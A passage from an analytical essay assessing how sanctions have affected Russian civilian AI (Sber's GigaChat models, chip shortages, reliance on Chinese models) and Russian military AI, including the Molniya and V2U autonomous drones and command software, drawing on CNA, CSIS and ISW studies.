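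GigaChat 4 again borrows a method from DeepSeek. A quarter of its 64 attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones, skip most of the earlier text to reduce the computing needed for long documents. A country short of accelerators has a strong reason to copy such designs.

Adapting a finished Chinese model takes far less computing than training a new one from a published design, but it leaves a company more dependent on whoever trained the original. The Russia Program found that Russian AI increasingly relies on Chinese models, but Sber can still train its own, which is a real achievement under sanctions. Still, Sber's progress fits the CNA team's 2021 view that Russia could follow closely and benefit from other countries' advances. The team doubted this in September 2022, which seems to have been too pessimistic, at least for Sber, but they could not have known that Chinese laboratories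 would publish so much. If those laboratories stop publishing, following them will become much harder.

### The case that sanctions have failed

The best argument against the CNA team is based on what Russia has managed to do despite the sanctions. Enough chips get past the controls for Sber to have trained two models of about 700 billion parameters. Developers who lack the hardware for training can download a strong open model, which customs controls cannot prevent. KCSI's *If You Can't Beat Them, Steal* makes the same point about stolen models, which can be copied and used without the supply chains that chips require. The departure of foreign competitors has also left Russian companies with a protected market. CNA itself saw "very considerable incentives to shock-develop Russian domestic alternatives". The state has added to these incentives with the AI law of July 2026, which took effect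 on 1 September and made technological independence a national goal, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

Gateway House writes that Russia's technology sector "should have collapsed" but instead had an AI market worth $6.3 billion in 2025. It cites GigaChat, YandexGPT and a Russian chip modelled on brain cells as evidence that "sanctions bring self-reliance". Ruslan Yunusov, co-founder of the Russian Quantum Center, has called Russia "one of just three nations with a full stack of IT capabilities", a claim that T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) describes as debatable.

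Much of this is correct, but it mainly rebuts predictions of a collapse. The CNA team expected delay, and Bendett said research would continue. Open models are the most serious challenge to their view because they remove most of the cost of training, but running them is still expensive. A single working copy of GigaChat 4 in its more compact format needs sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars on the open market, and a large service needs many copies.

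The argument about self-reliance is weaker. Sber's newest model uses Chinese methods, the model's instructions for outside users are written for American accelerators, and Sber's chief executive wants Chinese ones. Epifanova (2023), in *Tech Sanctions Against Russia*, found that the sanctions had worked differently from what Western governments assumed, but that Russia had scaled back its technological goals and become more dependent on third countries than ever. The evidence since then mostly supports her. However, the sanctions also carry a risk for the West. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* argues that export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade between China and Russia that Washington could not control. If China eventually makes more accelerators than it needs, the sanctions could become much less effective.

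### How much was already wrong

*In Russia, the Chips are Down*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, traces Russia's weakness in chips to the Soviet Union and blames heavy-handed state involvement then and now. Russia had other problems before 2022. Edmonds and colleagues cited an estimate by MIPT that Russia invested 350 times less in AI than China did. In 2019 MIPT ranked Russia between 20th and 30th in the world in AI overall. Stanford University's index ranked it 28th of 36 countries in November 2025. The two rankings use different methods, but they don't suggest that sanctions caused Russia to fall from a leading position in AI.

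Sanctions removed the usual way of coping with a weak chip industry, which is to buy chips from other countries. Most countries with AI companies make no advanced accelerators, and their developers order them from Nvidia or rent them from an American cloud provider. Without the invasion, Sber could have done the same.

Russia lost legal access to accelerators just as demand for them soared following OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the invasion. The Bell reports that nobody in Russia had bought expensive accelerators ahead of time. But Chinese companies had built up stocks before the United States tightened its controls on them, according to KCSI. A Russian company could have done the same in 2021, when the chips were still legal to buy.

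## Whether these limits hold back Russian military AI

The shortage of accelerators limits the models that Sber can train, but it may limit Russian weapons less, depending on what the armed forces want AI to do. Fink reviewed an April 2021 article in *Military Thought*, the main journal of the Russian General Staff, in which Major General V.M. Burenok discussed the options. Burenok is president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and used to head a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons to develop and buy.

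### Burenok on weapons and command

Burenok separates automation from what Russian military writers call *intellectualization*. An automated system follows rules its designers wrote in advance, while an intellectualized system can learn, make decisions under significant uncertainty using incomplete information of several kinds, and change its own software when no rule covers a situation. For example, an air-defence battery that fires at anything above a certain speed is automated. It would be intellectualized if it could identify an unfamiliar slow object as a new type of drone.

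He thought guiding a weapon was easier than commanding forces because the task is much narrower. Engineers know roughly what the weapon has to find and hit. A commander has incomplete information about a complicated battle, and in war "similar situations do not repeat themselves", so nobody can write rules for every case. Learning from examples is also difficult. According to an earlier article by Burenok and two co-authors, cited by Edmonds and colleagues, AI lacks the training data to produce creative or high-risk plans. In 2021, he wrote, automation could only prepare information for a commander, who still had to decide.

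Burenok listed five problems that Russia and every other country still had to solve:

1. Collecting political and military information from around the world and organising it so that a computer can identify threats.
2. Modelling how people reason in combat and turning this into working programs.
3. Letting specialists talk to the system in ordinary language, including loosely worded orders when lives are at risk.
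4. Planning and controlling combat using a constant stream of reconnaissance, maps, weather reports and other data.
5. Enabling systems to keep learning and build up skills while in use.

The first four are mostly about command and analysis. He also warned that letting any system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms was "a very risky path".

Fink called the five problems daunting and expected solving them to take a lot of time and scientific effort. She noticed that Burenok mentioned both American and Chinese work on AI but described only the American programmes, and avoided comparing them with Russia's. She thought the Russian military was "gradually progressing".

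### From civilian weakness to military weakness

According to Edmonds and colleagues, the Russian military expected civilian advances in AI to carry over into weapons. If that happened, the civilian sector's problems would carry over too. There were also few ways for the advances to reach the military, since direct cooperation between civilian and military organisations was "relatively low". Only some universities, such as Southern Federal University, worked with the Defence Ministry, and the team could not tell whether private companies were taking part.

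The defence industry also had trouble recruiting. Edmonds and colleagues quote the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, which found that in 2016 half of Russia's defence enterprises were short of staff and only 4 percent of the industry's specialists were under 30. These figures were already five years old, but the institute saw little evidence of improvement.

Before the war, Russia had more than 2,000 military drones and a lot of experience with them. By July 2018, its drones had flown over 23,000 missions in Syria, but none could properly strike a target. Edmonds and colleagues listed dozens of systems that supposedly used AI, but found that reports often mentioned "AI components" with hardly any further detail, which made it hard to tell what AI added.

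The first months of the invasion seemed to confirm the team's doubts. CNA found no sign of Russian AI in Ukraine. It reported in September 2022 that Russian troops were relying on Chinese DJI Mavic commercial drones to find targets and drop munitions, and that volunteers were supplying many of them. Russia also seemed to be turning to Iran for military drones. The Defence Ministry had just created an AI department to unite its scattered research, but CNA expected sanctions to have a lasting effect on Russia's ability to develop and field such weapons.

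AI is hard to spot, as the team noted. A drone that steers itself into a tank looks much like one flown by a skilled pilot, so the team's failure to find AI was only weak evidence that Russia wasn't using it.

In May 2024, when Bendett wrote *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* for the Center for a New American Security, he still found it difficult to tell whether these limits were holding back Russian military AI. But he was less pessimistic than the team had been, and wrote that the war and sanctions were constraining Russian AI "to a certain extent". He also found that the government was forcing the civilian and military sectors to cooperate more, which addressed one of the weaknesses the 2021 report had identified.

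### What Russia has fielded since

The strongest case against the pessimists is Bondar's (2026) *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bondar argues that Russia is adapting existing models and chips rather than trying to compete in frontier AI. Its developers test them in combat and get state money for mass production if they work. The study draws on more than 150 Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and a Ukrainian database of parts from captured weapons.

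The best example of scale is the Molniya, a small winged attack drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers first built it in garage workshops. Reports of its use in combat began in May 2024, and the state later paid to expand production. An operator chooses the target. If jamming then cuts the radio link, a simple vision program keeps the drone on course by following the target's contrast and movement, though it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. The first version reportedly cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, an older and more sophisticated attack drone. According to Bondar, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets in September 2025.

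The V2U seems to be far more autonomous. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quoted Ukraine's Defence Intelligence on the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". It can carry up to 3 kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres, and its computer is built around a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia embedded module. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have stayed in contact with them. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or other external link.

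The V2U drone's lack of a modem is good evidence that nobody was steering it. It doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because a crew could load a location or a picture before launch. The drone's software is stronger evidence that it did. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and classifies objects in images, which would be of little use to a drone flying to a fixed point.

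A drone may well select targets unaided but choose them badly, and none of these accounts gives a hit rate. Bondar describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked.

The claim that V2Us fight as a swarm has less support. It rests on accounts by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare, and Ukrainian intelligence did not address it, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Bondar thinks the drones may recognise each other by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference.

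### More cautious assessments

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko 2025), an Institute for the Study of War report published on 2 June 2025, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Stepanenko and CSIS disagree partly because they define "AI" differently. Stepanenko mostly reserves the term for drones that identify and choose targets themselves, and treats holding a lock on a target as a simpler function. By that definition, thousands of Molniyas don't count as AI drones. The V2U probably does, but Russia was still launching only 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six.

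Her report also has good evidence of failures. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested similar technology for almost two years called it "raw". Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which at that time were often a better answer to jamming than AI because a pilot controls them through a long, thin cable that jamming can't affect.

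Stepanenko thought the Kremlin's attempts to control volunteer developers might hold back innovation. One example was a Defence Ministry centre at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion, which reportedly made cheap drones that Ukraine could easily jam. But according to Bondar, a company called Sudoplatov later oversaw mass production of the Molniya, so state control seems at least compatible with mass-producing simple drones.

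It has worked less well for complicated ones. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a private company dependent on state contracts, presented a large combat drone that was supposed to command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that Russia ever fielded such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Edmonds and colleagues feared this kind of result from companies that depend on government money.

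The US Army's assessment is closest to the CNA team's. CRINK Alliance Project's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (December 2025) described Russia's deployment of AI weapons as varied but insufficient, and blamed sanctions, capital flight and the loss of IT specialists. However, it was judging Russia against Putin's April 2025 demand for AI in "comprehensive automated military management systems", which means command, the task Burenok had called harder. The CRINK Alliance Project also held that Russian military culture resists innovation from below, which is hard to reconcile with the Molniya. It supported this claim with a Radio Free Europe article about Russia falling behind the Chinese company DeepSeek.

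### One module or thousands of accelerators

Much of the disagreement is about chips. A Jetson Orin module costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. If Russia launched 50 V2Us every day, the highest rate that Stepanenko reported, it would need 18,250 modules a year, costing about $4.5 million. The same money would buy only 110 to 150 accelerators at $30,000 to $40,000 each, and training a leading model takes many thousands. Even if middlemen charged ten times the normal price for the modules, a year's supply would cost only as much as 1,100 to 1,500 accelerators.

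Modules are also much easier to get past the controls than training clusters. They can arrive a box at a time, and each is useful as soon as someone fits it into a drone. Nvidia designed them for robots and small devices, so they have many ordinary buyers, which makes it hard to tell who is supplying a weapons factory. A drone maker who can't get one can often use a weaker chip, since tracking a patch of contrast takes little computing.

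The most advanced accelerators would be no use in a small drone, because a chip like the Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts and would quickly drain the battery. American designers face the same limit, so Russia is at little disadvantage in small drones from being unable to buy the best chips.

Someone still has to train the drone's model, but that takes little computing power. The largest version of YOLOv5 has fewer than 200 million parameters, while GigaChat 3 Ultra has more than 3,000 times as many. A developer can train even that version of YOLOv5 on a single good graphics card.

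The parts in captured drones suggest that the controls have failed to keep ordinary electronics out. Bondar counted 705 components that could support AI, and US-based companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. The count includes every processor that could run AI in theory, so it doesn't show how many of the drones used AI.

### Command is still harder

Russia has made less progress with command, as Burenok expected. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, found that the military had shifted its effort from a single network linking sensors, commanders and weapons to small programs for particular tasks. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in drone management software.

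The most successful of these programs is Glaz/Groza. A drone operator marks a target with one click, and the software works out its coordinates and calculates how the artillery should aim. This has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes. The calculation uses fixed firing tables, so by Burenok's definition it is automation rather than AI. Glaz/Groza shows that an army can gain a lot from software that doesn't use AI.

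The Russian military's own ratings show a similar divide. On a nine-point scale of technological readiness, where 9 means proven in use, it rates the analysis of images and sound at 6 to 9 and the analysis of text at 1 to 3, according to CSIS. The low score for text probably has more to do with a lack of approved software than with the technology, because anyone can download a foreign model that handles text well. CSIS expects Russian engineers to adapt such models for military use. The models could save a lot of time, because commanders and their staffs spend over 55 percent of their planning time on documents.

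Sanctions explain only part of the delay. CSIS mainly blames state institutes that build missiles well but struggle with software, and that still collect users' requirements on paper questionnaires. But the shortage of accelerator chips could become a bigger obstacle as headquarters start to use large language models, which need far more computing power than a drone does. The shortage is therefore likely to hurt command more than weapons.

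### Was the 2021 judgement wrong?

The V2U has an American computing module, Chinese motors and batteries, and software based on a program anyone can download. It largely fits Edmonds and colleagues' claim that Russia could excel at turning other countries' AI into weapons. The CSIS evidence supports that claim and doesn't contradict their view that Russia was unlikely to produce breakthroughs of its own.

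They were less successful at predicting how it would happen. They had looked mainly at the Defence Ministry, state companies and universities, but volunteers and small workshops did much of the work. Civilian technology may also have been easier to adapt for military use than they expected. A Lancet operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last seconds of an attack, and the drone's maker, ZALA, sells software called IRRA for monitoring pipelines and fires. Bondar infers that they are the same software. This is plausible, but the main evidence is the similarity of the names.

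The 2022 forecast of lasting harm from sanctions looks too pessimistic for small drones. It may still be right for large ones such as Kronshtadt's, which take years to develop and need parts that are harder to replace.

It is also doubtful that Russia could lead the world in AI weapons, because Ukraine has been developing similar ones. Stepanenko writes that in May 2025 a Ukrainian company reported the first autonomous combat missions of a "mothership" drone, which can carry two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres.
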